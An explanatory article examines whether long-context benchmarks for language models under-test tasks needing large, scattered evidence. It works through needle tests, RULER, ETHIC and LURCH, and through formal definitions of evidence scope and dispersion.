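# Is long-context capability in language models under-tested on tasks that need large, scattered evidence?

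## Context windows, needle tests and the question at issue

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text in response, such as an answer or a summary. Its context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once, including the user's instructions and any earlier conversation. Long-context capability is the ability to do useful work when the window holds a great deal of text. Developers advertise this capability heavily, but researchers disagree about how well the usual tests measure it. Omer Goldman and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and judged that tasks needing a lot of widely scattered information were severely under-explored.

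### Tokens and windows

Developers measure text in tokens, which can be single characters, whole words or parts of longer words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. At three quarters of a word per token, a fair rule of thumb, a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Google's developer guide *Long context* equates a million tokens with eight average English novels or 50,000 lines of code. Page counts are less precise. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, which would make a million tokens 2,500 pages, but the website AI Toolbox puts the same number at 1,500 pages.

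Windows of this size are recent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the earliest language models handled a few dozen tokens at most; Google's BERT took several hundred in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-3 a few thousand in 2020. The nine models tested in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) had windows from 4,096 tokens, for Meta's Llama 2, to 128,000, for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 with a window of up to a million tokens, and *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) reported that Google's researchers had reached 10 million internally.

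By 2026 a context window of a million tokens was ordinary. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives that figure for a model released in September, and so does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and the other 128,000 are for the model's output. A few developers have announced windows of 4 or 10 million tokens. The window a customer gets can be much smaller. According to AI Toolbox, it is 32,000 tokens in the Gemini app without a paid plan.

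Developers whose documents did not fit into a small window could use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool picks out the passages that look relevant to the question and passes only those to the model. Google recommends the more direct approach of using a large window and supplying all the relevant material at the start. That advice is good only if the model can use the material. The size of the window does not show whether it can, because it only limits how much text the model can be given.

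### The needle test

In November 2023 the developer Gregory Kamradt ran a simple test on two of the long-window models then available. According to the code's PyPI page, *Needle In A Haystack*, the tester places a fact (the needle) somewhere in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve it, then repeats this with the needle at different depths and with haystacks of different lengths.

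Suppose a tester joins eight novels into one text of a million tokens and, halfway through, inserts the sentence "The ferryman at Lisk keeps his spare key under the third oar." The tester then asks, at the end of the text, where the ferryman keeps his spare key. The model passes if its answer mentions the third oar. The inserted sentence, called the needle, is about 15 tokens long, or fifteen millionths of the input. The right answer doesn't depend on the novels and would stay the same if the tester replaced them with tax law.

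Kamradt's first runs, charted in *LLM Context Length Testing*, did find weaknesses. He tested GPT-4 at 15 depths and 15 lengths, and it began to miss needles placed between 10% and 50% of the way through long inputs. He tested Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at 35 depths and 35 lengths, and its accuracy fell as the text grew.

The needle test caught on for practical reasons. Testers don't have to write questions about a real book or grade the answers by hand; in the Claude run, GPT-4 did the grading. They can make the test any length by adding filler, without changing the task. Because the needle is made up, a model can't answer from what it learned in training. *A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the tasks in existing benchmarks into seven types and treats the needle test as its own type. The test also became a selling point. Google Cloud's *Long context*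 page advertises the million-token window with "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)".

According to Google's guide for developers, the figure of about 99% applies only to a single needle, and accuracy with several needles is lower and varies a good deal. The guide advises that someone who wants 100 separate facts at 99% accuracy would probably have to send 100 requests, paying for the whole input each time. Even then, if the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 100 facts right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, which may not be enough for a task that needs the complete set.

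The plain needle test became saturated within about a year, meaning that leading models scored too high on it for the results to distinguish between them. Even near-perfect scores did not establish that models can retrieve reliably. In *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, Yu, Qi and colleagues found that models with such scores still failed in some basic cases unless the prompt led them through enough intermediate steps.

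### RULER and its successor

The needle test measures retrieval, which means finding particular information in the text. Many tasks also need aggregation, which means combining many items from the text into one answer, for example by counting or ranking them. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Nvidia, was the first widely used benchmark to add aggregation to the needle test. It has 13 tasks in four categories, and a program can generate all of them at any length.

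Eight of the 13 tasks are needle tasks, most of them harder than Kamradt's. In some, the text contains several similar needles and the model has to return only the right one. In the extreme version, the whole haystack consists of other needles. Other tasks require the model to return every value that belongs to one name, or to answer several queries at once.

One task tests multi-hop tracing, where each step depends on the one before. Statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through the text, and the model has to list every variable that equals 12345.

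Two tasks test aggregation by giving the model a long run of words and asking for the most frequent ones, ten in the first task and three in the second. In the second task, the word of rank *k* appears *N k*^(−α) / ζ(α) times, where *N* is the total number of words, α sets how steeply the frequencies fall, and the zeta function ζ(α) makes the counts add up to *N*. The top word is treated as noise and left out of the answer. With α at 2, the three answer words make up about 15%, 7% and 4% of the text, and the next word makes up 2.4%. Lowering α brings the counts closer together and makes the task harder.

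The last two tasks are question answering. Hsieh and colleagues took questions from existing datasets, each answerable from a short passage, and placed that passage among unrelated ones. They describe this as a more realistic needle test, with the question as the query and the passage as the needle.

RULER tested 17 models on 13 tasks, using 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and averaged each model's task scores at each length. It set the pass mark at 85.6%, the average that Llama 2 7B, a small older model, scored at 4,000 tokens. A model's "effective length" is the longest input at which its average still beats that mark.

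| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | Score at 4K | Score at 128K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 32K | 96.9 | 53.7 |
| GradientAI Llama 3 70B | 1M | 16K | 95.1 | 72.1 |
| LWM 7B | 1M | under 4K | 82.3 | 65.0 |

Sixteen of the 17 models fell below the mark before they reached their advertised length. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was tested only up to about an eighth of its window. All 17 advertised at least 32,000 tokens, and ten were still above the mark at that length. Nearly all the models had done almost perfectly on the plain needle test.

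The gap between advertised and usable length was real in 2024, but the effective lengths are rough estimates. GradientAI's model scored 85.4% at 32,000 tokens, 0.2 points below the threshold, and that shortfall halved its effective length. Effective length also depends on both a model's general ability and how much its score drops as inputs get longer. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, LWM's score fell 17 points and Qwen2's fell 43, but LWM has a much shorter effective length because it was already below the threshold at 4,000 tokens.

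The errors are more informative than the averages. Hsieh and colleagues analyzed Yi-34B, an open model with a 200,000-token window. Its score fell by about 15 points when the number of queries rose from one to eight, and by about 40 at 256,000 tokens when the haystack was filled with other needles. The common-words task also revealed two failures that would not show up in a plain needle test. At 128,000 tokens, over 80% of Yi-34B's output was copied from the worked example at the top of the prompt. Mistral 7B sometimes answered with "the", "an" and "a", which are frequent in English but not in the list.

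RULER is still mainly a retrieval benchmark, though. Ten of its 13 tasks (eight needle tasks and two question-answering tasks) depend mostly on finding the right place in the text. A model that scored zero on the two aggregation tasks but perfectly on the other eleven would average 84.6%, one point short of the pass mark. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether their artificial tasks predict performance on realistic ones. They recommend RULER as a convenient check on behavior that should not take precedence over more realistic tests.

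Developers still report RULER scores. In November 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, recorded an overall score of 94.6% for A.X K2, a model from South Korea's SK Telecom, with 97.5% at 4,000 tokens and 86.6% at 256,000. By the 2024 rule, the model has an effective length of at least 256,000 tokens, twice the longest input in the original study. Its overall score is close to saturation, but its performance still declines as inputs get longer.

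*One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to 26 languages and added cases where the needle does not exist, so a model must be able to answer that there is nothing to find. *RULERv2*, also from 2025, aims to identify which skill failed when a model scores low on a task that mixes several. Its tasks get harder in stages, from basic retrieval to solving a problem with what the model has retrieved, in three areas: picking one needle among many, collecting several values for one name, and answering questions over many documents. All the models tested, seven closed and 24 with public weights, got worse as the input grew, including those with million-token windows. Explicitly splitting the work into retrieving first and solving second worked better than doing both in a single step, and models that reasoned in writing before answering made that split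 on their own. Even the best of the open models had trouble with plain retrieval and copying, which lowered their scores on the harder stages.

This makes *RULERv2* better for diagnosis. It does less to close the other gap in RULER, because all three areas start with finding particular items and none is built around counting or ranking across most of a text.

### What is in dispute

A model that accepts a million tokens and can find any one sentence among them may still be unable to use most of them. A user might paste in 400 customer complaints and ask what share mention late delivery, or paste in a novel and ask which character changes allegiance most often. In both cases, the required evidence, meaning the parts of the input needed to reach the correct answer, is a large part of the text, and no single passage contains the answer.

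People who doubt that models can use large amounts of scattered evidence tend to conflate three claims. One is that few tests require this ability. That claim is about what researchers have built, so checking it means going through the benchmarks and working out how much of the text each task needs. People often cite RULER's results in support, but RULER contains two tasks of this kind, so it counts slightly against the claim.

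Another claim is that models do badly on such tests. RULER does provide evidence about this claim, but only for models from 2024, and every new release can change the answer. The claim is also independent of the first, because a few good tests would be enough to reveal a weakness, and models could be good at these tasks even if there are hardly any tests to show it.

Another claim is that all this matters to users. *Needle Threading*, a study of retrieval in inputs of nearly a million tokens, assumes that many real decisions depend on details scattered across mostly irrelevant documents. That is plausible, but retrieval experiments cannot show how often people bring such work to a model, or how much of the text the work requires. A lawyer looking for the termination clause in a long contract needs one passage, and a search tool may find it more efficiently than a full read. The person with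 the 400 complaints does need nearly all of them, but could have the model label each complaint separately and use a short program to count the labels. The user might then lose very little if the model cannot aggregate over a long text in one pass.

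## Measuring how much evidence a task needs and how scattered it is

Checking the claim that few tests need a lot of scattered evidence requires rating each test, and that takes a definition of "a lot" and of "scattered". *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) describes the two properties in words. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) turns them into formulas and adds a measure of reasoning. The formulas keep the earlier names but cover less than the descriptions, and the two approaches give opposite ratings to some tasks.

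### The definitions in words

Goldman and colleagues classify a task by the information it requires, regardless of input length. They define scope as the minimum amount of that information. They don't fix a unit, such as tokens, sentences, relations or table cells. A rater can use any measure that reliably tracks how hard the task is for an established solver.

Dispersion, which some versions of the paper call "diffusion", is how hard the required information is to find. Of two similar tasks, the information is harder to find in the one where it is more obscured, for example by indirect wording; sparser, with more irrelevant text mixed in; or less redundant, so that fewer places in the text supply it. Suppose a user asks for a company's profit in 2025. The figure is more obscured if the annual report gives it only as "double last year's", sparser if 80 pages of notes separate that remark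 from last year's figure, and less redundant if the chairman's letter doesn't repeat it.

Goldman and colleagues illustrate scope and dispersion with four questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's estimated population needs one small snippet that is easy to find, so scope and dispersion are both low. A question about how many syllables the article contains needs all of it, so scope is large, but dispersion is still low if counting syllables is straightforward, because the reader doesn't have to search for anything. Whether the mayor's election came before or after Hurricane Sandy depends on snippets from two parts of the article, so dispersion is higher than for the population question. They rate the hardest question, what makes the city prominent on the world stage, high on both properties.

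They deliberately left both notions informal. They argue that "difficulty" and "quantity of information" are vague until someone specifies a family of tasks, and they wanted a shared vocabulary that would still apply as the field developed. As a result, two raters can disagree with no way to settle the matter. For example, the definition of dispersion has no rule for a task whose evidence is well hidden but stated in six places.

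### The formulas

Qin and colleagues begin by marking the evidence in the input as a set of passages, and they merge any that touch or overlap. Let *L* be the length of the input in tokens, *S* the total length of the evidence passages, and *H* the distance from the first evidence token to the last, counting both. Then:

scope = *S* / *L*

dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

Scope is the share of the input that is evidence. It is similar to "information coverage" in *ETHIC* (2024), which is measured in chunks of text instead of tokens. Dispersion is the amount of non-evidence text between the first and last evidence passages (*H* − *S*) divided by the total amount of non-evidence text (*L* − *S*). It ranges from 0, when the evidence forms a single block, to 1, when the evidence stretches from the first token of the input to the last.

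If a 100,000-token input has evidence at tokens 9,001–9,200, 50,001–50,300 and 89,501–90,000, the passages are 200, 300 and 500 tokens long, so *S* is 1,000 and scope is 1%. *H* runs from token 9,001 to token 90,000, which is 81,000 tokens. That span contains 80,000 of the input's 99,000 non-evidence tokens, so dispersion is 80,000/99,000, or about 0.81.

Reasoning depth has no counterpart in the 2024 definitions. Qin and colleagues draw a graph of the steps from the evidence to the answer and count the steps on the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before. In their example, the question is which of two films, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*, came out first. The two release years can be looked up independently, so both lookups are at depth one. Comparing the years adds a step, which gives the question a depth of two. The depth would still be two with 20 films. A question has depth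 one if a reader can copy the answer straight from the text.

Goldman and colleagues treat multi-step questions as more dispersed, because the reader has to find at least two snippets. Measuring depth, the length of the chain of steps, separately from the search for evidence is an improvement, since a count over hundreds of items can be shallow and a puzzle built on three sentences can be deep. But depth is hard to measure exactly. Qin and colleagues had two models draw graphs of the steps for 6,550 questions. The models agreed on the depth for 65.6% of them and differed by one step for another 31.6%. Two people then compared pairs of graphs. Of the 20 pairs whose depths differed, one person found both graphs acceptable in 18 and the other in only three.

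All three measures also depend on who marks the evidence, and how generously. Where a source came without marked evidence, Qin and colleagues had a model extract every passage that might be even tangentially useful, then widened each one to its whole paragraph or table. Another model had to answer the question correctly three times from the widened passages alone. This shows that the passages are sufficient but, as Qin and colleagues point out, not that all of them are necessary, so their scope is not the minimal quantity that Goldman and colleagues had in mind. For example, if the answer is one figure in a 2,000-token table, the whole table counts towards the scope.

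Dispersion is even more sensitive to a stray passage. If the only marked evidence in a 100,000-token input is a 1,000-token block at tokens 50,001–51,000, dispersion is 0. If the annotator also marks an unnecessary 100-token paragraph at the start, scope rises only from 1% to 1.1%, but dispersion rises from 0 to 0.50.

### What the dispersion formula misses

The table applies the formulas to six ways of placing evidence in an input of 100,000 tokens.

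| Evidence | Amount (tokens) | Scope (share) | Dispersion (formula) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One block | 1,000 | 1% | 0 |
| The three passages in the worked example | 1,000 | 1% | 0.81 |
| Two facts of 500 tokens, one at each end | 1,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Ten passages of 100 tokens, evenly spaced from start to end | 1,000 | 1% | 1 |
| A count over many passages, from start to end | 60,000 | 60% | 1 |
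| The whole input | 100,000 | 100% | undefined |

The formula gives two facts at opposite ends of the text the same dispersion as ten passages spread evenly through it, because only the outermost passages and the total amount of evidence affect the result. The question about the mayor of New York could therefore score 1 if one snippet opened the article and the other closed it. The question about the world stage could not score higher, although Goldman and colleagues consider it more dispersed. Reporting the number of separate passages alongside the score fixes most of this problem.

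Adding irrelevant text also changes the dispersion score. Adding 100,000 tokens of filler to the end of the worked example lowers dispersion from 0.81 to 0.40, even though the three passages remain the same distance apart. Adding the filler between the passages instead raises dispersion to 0.90.

Dispersion means little when scope is very high. When the whole input is evidence, the formula divides zero by zero. When all but 1,000 tokens are evidence, dispersion is 0 if the other 1,000 come at the end and 1 if they are in the middle. This affects the tasks that matter most here. If the 400 customer complaints in the late-delivery example directly follow one another, a rater who marks every complaint in full gets one merged block with a dispersion of 0, while a rater who marks only the sentences about delivery may get a value near 1.

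The formula doesn't measure how obscured the evidence is. Replacing "spare key" in a needle with "the duplicate he had cut in March" makes the needle harder to find without changing any positions. Redundancy can even push the result in the wrong direction. If a text states a fact in the introduction and again in the last chapter, Goldman and colleagues would call it easier to find than a fact stated once. But if an annotator marks both statements, which is more likely when the prompt asks for everything useful, the dispersion is close to 1.

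The formula is still useful. It gives the same result to everyone who has marked the same passages, which the verbal definition does not. It also works well for comparing versions of one task when the tester controls where the evidence goes. But it measures how widely the evidence is spread, so a high value is a weak reason to call a task hard to search.

### Amount and share

Goldman and colleagues define scope as an absolute quantity, and Qin and colleagues define it as a share of the input. These definitions can rank tasks in opposite orders. For example, a task that needs 1% of a million-token input has 10,000 tokens of evidence, twice the 5,000 in a task that needs 10% of a 50,000-token input.

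The evidence's share of the input also changes whenever the tester changes the length. The 15-token needle about the ferryman's key would be about 0.4% of a 4,000-token input, 250 times its share of a million tokens, but the model needs the same 15 tokens in both. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured the amount of evidence and its share separately in seven datasets that developers use to train models on long inputs. It split each document into chunks of at most 1,200 characters and traced which chunks the sample answer drew on. When a document was ten times as long, the answers used only about 40% more chunks, so the share fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The dataset with the fewest pieces of evidence per answer had the highest share because its documents were the shortest. These are training examples, not tests, and the figures describe what the answers used,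 which may be less than a full answer needed. They still show how easily a long document can make a task look more demanding than it is.

Whether scope means the amount of evidence or its share of the input also affects whether a task can have high scope and sparse evidence at once. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a thesis on searching Danish and Polish laws, rates its own task by the 2024 definitions and calls the evidence sparse because the relevant passages are a small portion of the document. If sparse means a small share and scope also means share, no task can have both, and the gap that Goldman and colleagues describe as under-explored would be partly a result of the definitions. If scope means amount, a task can have both. For example, 10,000 tokens of evidence scattered over a million tokens is a large amount of evidence but a small share of the input.

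The amount of evidence limits how far a perfect search could shrink the input. A search tool that found exactly the right 10,000 tokens in a million could pass them to a model with a small context window, whereas 600,000 tokens of evidence would still need a very large one. The evidence's share of the input shows how much of the text is irrelevant. A rating should give both figures, and Qin and colleagues repeated one of their analyses with evidence tokens in place of the share.

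### Ruling out alternatives

A lawyer points to a clause that lets a supplier raise prices and asks, "Is there any other clause like this?" If the correct answer is no, there is no passage to mark as evidence, and a reader has to check the rest of the contract to be sure of that one-word answer.

Theoretical computer science has an exact concept for this, the certificate. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (Dahiya and Mahajan, 2022) defines it for functions that take a string of bits and return yes or no. A certificate for a given input is a set of positions such that every input with the same bits in those positions gives the same answer. The size of the smallest certificate is a precise version of scope, when scope is defined as a minimum. An input can have several smallest certificates. The paper defines the worst-case size separately for yes inputs and no inputs because the two sizes can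 be very different.

Suppose the contract has 300 clauses. If another clause allows price rises, that clause is enough to answer the question. If none does, the certificate consists of all 299 others, because a change to any one of them could make the answer yes. Similarly, if the question is whether at least ten of 400 complaints mention late delivery, proving a yes takes ten complaints that mention it, and proving a no takes 391 that don't. An exact count needs all 400, whatever the result. Scope therefore depends on the answer as well as the question. A benchmark full of "is there any" questions requires little evidence if the answer is nearly always yes.

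Dahiya and Mahajan distinguish the certificate, which is the evidence that settles the answer, from query complexity, which is the number of positions that a procedure has to look up in the worst case. A needle test may require searching the whole text, because the model doesn't know where the needle is, but its certificate is only the needle.

The definition has to be relaxed for ordinary text, though not for strings of bits. Applied strictly, it would give almost every question full scope, since some unread page might contain a correction. A sensible convention is to count unread text as required only if the question or the type of document makes it plausible that the text would change the answer. The usual signs are words in the question such as "any other", "all", "how many", "first", "latest" and "never", or a document such as a contract with later amendments.

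How much text a "no" requires also depends on what the input contains. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) shows this with the question of whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title. It gives the same list of titles, none with the phrase, under three descriptions. The answer is no if the list is the official index for the whole conference, but unknown if it is the top 20 results of a keyword search or a complete index of the main track only. Finding nothing justifies a no only when the evidence completely covers what the question asks about. A complete index can therefore reduce the required evidence from thousands of pages of papers to a few pages of titles, plus the line that identifies the index as complete.

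Automatic annotation handles such questions badly. Suppose the procedure of Qin and colleagues were applied to the lawyer's question, using a contract with no other such clause. The extraction step would probably return only the clause the lawyer already had. Given that clause alone, a second model might answer "no" and match the reference answer three times. The procedure would then confirm a scope below 1% for a task that needs nearly the whole contract. A more careful model would reply that it could not tell, and the question would be dropped from the benchmark. Published scope figures based on extracted passages are therefore probably too low for questions about absence. Min and colleagues also found that models often treat partial evidence as complete, which is a reason to have a person judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

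### Rating a task by hand

*CRAwLeR* shows that a useful rating can be short. In its task, a search system has to find a passage of law whose relevance depends on another passage that it refers to. The paper rates scope as low because most questions depend on one target passage and one reference, both short. It rates the evidence as obscured because neither passage is enough alone, but adds that a simple pattern search can pick out legal cross-references, which weakens the claim. It found no restatements of the relevant information elsewhere, and rates dispersion as high overall. Its authors say they have no legal training, which matters because how obscure a passage seems depends on the reader.

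The same can be done for any task in seven steps, preferably on a sample of its questions and by two people working separately.

1. Write down the question and its correct answer, and measure the input in tokens.
2. Mark the smallest set of passages from which a careful reader could reach the answer. Strike out each passage in turn, and leave it out if the answer still follows without it.
3. Have someone else look for passages you missed. The reviewers of *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, sorted such candidates into four groups: required but missing, duplicate, merely related, and wrong. Add only the required ones to the evidence, and keep a count of the duplicates.
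4. If the answer depends on ruling something out, add all the text where a counterexample could stand, or a complete index if the input has one.
5. Record the amount of evidence, its share of the input, the number of separate passages and the dispersion from the formula.
6. Judge how obscured and how redundant the evidence is, with a sentence of reasons for each. A good check on obscurity is whether a search for the question's own words would turn up every passage. The duplicates from step 3 show the redundancy.
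7. Count the longest chain of dependent steps, with one operation per step. Lookups that don't depend on each other share a level, and counting or comparing many items is a single step. Leave out double-checking and the act of stating the answer. Treat a difference of one step between raters as normal.

Suppose each of the 400 complaints is 150 tokens long and arrives in an email with another 100 tokens of greetings and disclaimers, split evenly before and after it. The input is 100,000 tokens. A rater who marks whole complaints records 60,000 tokens of evidence, a share of 60%, in 400 passages with a dispersion just under 1. The strict minimum is 47,000 tokens if 100 of the complaints mention late delivery and one 20-token sentence settles each of those, while the other 300 have to be read in full to rule it out. The evidence is moderately obscured, since some customers will write "still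 waiting after three weeks" and never use the word "late", and it has no redundancy, because each complaint counts once. The depth is only three, since the steps are to check each complaint, count the matches, and divide by 400.

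## Surveying existing benchmarks for large, scattered evidence

Three research groups have each rated many long-context tests. In 2024, Goldman and colleagues sorted the tests in the literature into a table, using their own judgment. Later that year, *ETHIC* used a language model to identify which parts of the input each question needed. In October 2026, Qin and colleagues published measurements of the evidence behind 6,550 questions. All three found that tests needing a lot of evidence were uncommon, but they examined different tests, and none covered the whole field.

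### The 2024 table

The appendix to Goldman and colleagues' position paper lists the tests they considered, sorted into four cells by whether scope and dispersion, as defined in words, are each low or high. The list has 89 entries. An entry can be a whole dataset or a few tasks from a larger benchmark, so RULER appears six times.

| Scope (amount) | Dispersion (difficulty of finding) | Entries | Examples |
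| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | 23 | Questions about one research paper (Qasper); RULER's simpler needle tasks |
| Low | High | 32 | Multi-hop questions (MuSiQue, HotpotQA); code completion (RepoBench-P); questions on financial reports (DocFinQA) |
| High | Low | 16 | Meeting summaries that answer a query (QMSum); counting passages (PassageCount) |
| High | High | 18 | Summaries of government reports (GovReport), bills (BillSum) and meetings (MeetingBank) |

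The paper concludes that most tasks are demanding on only one of the two properties, and that tasks demanding on both are under-represented. The counts narrowly support the first conclusion, with 48 of the 89 entries (54%) high on exactly one property. They support the second less strongly. A fifth of the entries are high on both, slightly more than are high on scope and low on dispersion. The share high on both drops to 15% if every task named in an entry counts separately, because benchmarks made of many small tasks mostly have low scope. BABILong, for example, has 20 tasks, all with low scope. Even so, the abstract's phrase "severely under-explored" is hard to justify from these numbers alone.

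The contents of the cell are better evidence. Fifteen of its 18 entries are summarization datasets. Another is a text-simplification task from one of those 15 datasets. The last two, a reasoning exercise called Long ListOps and a retrieval task, come from Long Range Arena, a 2020 benchmark for comparing efficient model designs. The cell has no question-answering tasks and none that require counting or ranking items scattered through a long natural text.

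The summarization datasets also have fairly short inputs. Goldman and colleagues rate book summarization much higher in scope than most tasks, but still limited, because the texts are at most 20,000 tokens long. Even a summary that depended on every word of the longest texts would need evidence filling only 2% of a million-token window. So in 2024, researchers already had tests that needed most of the input and made the important parts hard to pick out, but the inputs were too short to require a large amount of evidence.

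The 20,000-token limit is probably too low, though. The three works cited for it are GovReport, SummScreen (a set of screenplays), and ZeroSCROLLS (a mixed collection), none of which is primarily a set of books. BookSum is in the table but isn't cited for the limit, and an average novel has about 125,000 tokens if eight of them make a million. *ETHIC* also cites *BooookScore*, a 2024 study of book-length summarization that the table leaves out. So at least a few summarization tests with much longer inputs seem to have existed already.

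Goldman and colleagues were not surprised by the gap. Researchers usually make long tests in one of two ways. They can take a familiar task, such as question answering, and move it to a field with longer documents, but they can't easily lengthen those documents as models improve. Or they can add filler to a short task, which works at any length but doesn't increase the amount of evidence the task requires. Coherent texts that are long enough to test current models are also scarce. Goldman and colleagues suggest using material from law, finance and medicine, where relevant information tends to be harder to find, and tasks that require aggregating structured data such as tables.

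### Where the table and the text disagree

The 2024 survey gives RULER's aggregation tasks opposite ratings in its main text and its table. The text uses the common-words task as its example of the highest scope with low dispersion, because the task requires information from the whole input. The table lists both aggregation tasks under low scope and high dispersion.

Finding the ten most frequent words in a long list requires counting words across nearly the whole list, none of which is hidden.

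The text and the table conflict on two more entries. The text cites SQuALITY, a summarization dataset, as an example of very high dispersion and describes the aggregation tasks in ZeroSCROLLS as raising dispersion, but the table lists both under low dispersion. If the text is correct in all three cases, the cell for entries high on both properties should hold 20 entries instead of 18.

Some placements also depend on which answers a dataset contains. CUAD and ContractNLI, two contract datasets, are both in low-scope cells. That is reasonable when the contract contains the relevant clause, but not when the correct answer is that it doesn't.

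None of this changes the totals much, but it makes the table weaker evidence about any one test than about the literature as a whole. Anyone choosing a test should therefore rate it again from a sample of its questions.

### Information coverage

*ETHIC* replaced the researchers' judgment with a model's. It divides each input into chunks of up to 512 tokens and shows them one at a time, with the question, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which decides whether the chunk might be necessary for the answer. Let *T* be the number of chunks, and let *m*ⱼ be 1 if GPT-4o marks chunk *j* as necessary and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

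information coverage = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*_T) / *T*

The figure for a benchmark is the average over its examples.

| Benchmark | Information coverage |
| --- | --- |
| LooGLE | 9.6% |
| Loong | 14.4% |
| ∞Bench | 16.5% |
| L-Eval | 35.4% |
| BAMBOO | 41.4% |
| ZeroSCROLLS | 56.1% |
| ETHIC | 91.0% |

RULER and the plain needle test have no figure, because their coverage depends on the settings the tester chooses.

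Tasks vary a lot within each benchmark, which these averages don't show. LooGLE has the lowest coverage, but its tasks fall into three of the four cells in the 2024 table. Its short-dependency questions are low on both properties, its long-dependency questions are high on dispersion only, and its summaries are high on both. A benchmark with an average of 10% could therefore contain a useful set of demanding tasks.

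Measuring coverage in chunks rather than tokens also makes the percentages higher. A 15-token needle in a 100,000-token input is 0.015% of the tokens, but it makes one of the input's 196 chunks necessary, so its coverage is about 0.5%, over 30 times as much. GPT-4o's instructions also raise the percentages, since they tell it to mark chunks that are only potentially necessary. But GPT-4o can miss a chunk that matters only in combination with another one. For example, a chunk that names a company's owner may look irrelevant to a question about where the company's profits went. *ETHIC* acknowledges this problem but doesn't estimate its size.

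### Tests built for high coverage

Having found that existing benchmarks had low coverage, the team behind *ETHIC* built its own, with 1,986 questions on novels, British parliamentary debates, medical studies and court cases. It has four tasks:

- Recalling: list every item of a certain kind, such as all the characters in a novel.
- Summarizing: write a separate summary of each section.
- Organizing: put shuffled summaries of the sections back into their original order.
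- Attributing: find which of the supplied studies belong to a particular review, or which passages cite a particular court case.

Multiplying the average input length by the coverage gives a rough amount of evidence for each task. The range covers the different document types.

| Task | Rough amount of evidence (tokens) | Best score | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling | 23,000–72,000 | 69.1% | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
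| Summarizing | 27,000–71,000 | 3.1 out of 5 | GPT-4o |
| Organizing | 31,000–70,000 | 54.5% | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Attributing | 28,000–47,000 | 45.1% | Qwen2.5 72B |

These amounts are high estimates because every marked chunk counts in full. In the recalling task, a chunk that mentions one character once contributes all 512 tokens. But listing every character also requires checking the rest of the text for others, so a careful rater would probably count most of the novel anyway. Even if the amounts were reduced substantially, the tasks on novels would need more evidence than the 20,000-token texts that Goldman and colleagues described as the limit.

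The nine models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about models in use now. Difficulty in writing long outputs also lowered the scores. Recalling and summarizing both require long answers, and the models often got stuck repeating themselves. By one measure, 91% of the word sequences in GPT-4o's recalling answers were repetitions, compared with 28% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *ETHIC* lists among its limitations that the test can't separate this difficulty from difficulty in reading a long input.

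The same problem affects its main comparison. The team had GPT-4o write ordinary questions about one or a few chunks of the same documents. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did consistently better on these than on the high-coverage tasks, and its score fell less as the documents got longer. This is consistent with coverage making a task harder, but the ordinary questions also differed in the type of work and the length of the answer.

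*ETHIC* therefore contributes to the dispute over coverage mostly by showing that a team could build high-coverage tests from natural text in 2024, using a model to prepare most of the reference answers. Its longest inputs average 94,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the context windows that developers advertise today.

### What 6,550 questions from 2026 look like

Qin and colleagues built the LURCH benchmark from existing ones to study what makes long-context questions hard. The statistics they gathered along the way are the most detailed available for current tests. The team began with 323,040 questions from 26 sources and kept 6,550 from 17. Those 17 sources come from 12 datasets, because a source can be one part of a larger benchmark.

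The median input is 103,000 tokens, and the median scope is 0.66% of the input. In an input of median length, that would be about 700 tokens, or less than two pages. Only 11% of the questions have all their evidence in a single block. A typical LURCH question therefore has a small amount of evidence in several places, which matches the largest cell in the 2024 table.

Longer inputs don't come with broader questions. The correlation between input length and scope as a share of the input is −0.24 when both are on a logarithmic scale, and it is still slightly negative among questions from the same source. We would expect a weak negative correlation if the amount of evidence stayed about the same while the surrounding text grew.

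Training data follow a similar pattern. *LongForge* (Chen et al.) examined seven training datasets and found that the median answer drew on five passages, and that answers used 12.1% of a document's chunks on average. In the dataset with the longest documents, the figure was 2.5%. Four out of five questions asked for a single piece of information. Models trained on such data get little practice at combining many items, however long the documents are.

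The median in LURCH is low in large part because of how researchers made two of its sources, which provide 56% of its questions. HotpotQA originally came with short Wikipedia snippets, and its long version adds the full text of other Wikipedia articles that the original articles cite. DocFinQA took questions written for an average of under 700 words of financial text and supplied the whole report instead, which raised the average to 123,000 words and left the original text as less than 0.6% of the total. Both lengthen a short task with text that it doesn't need, a practice Goldman and colleagues had complained about.

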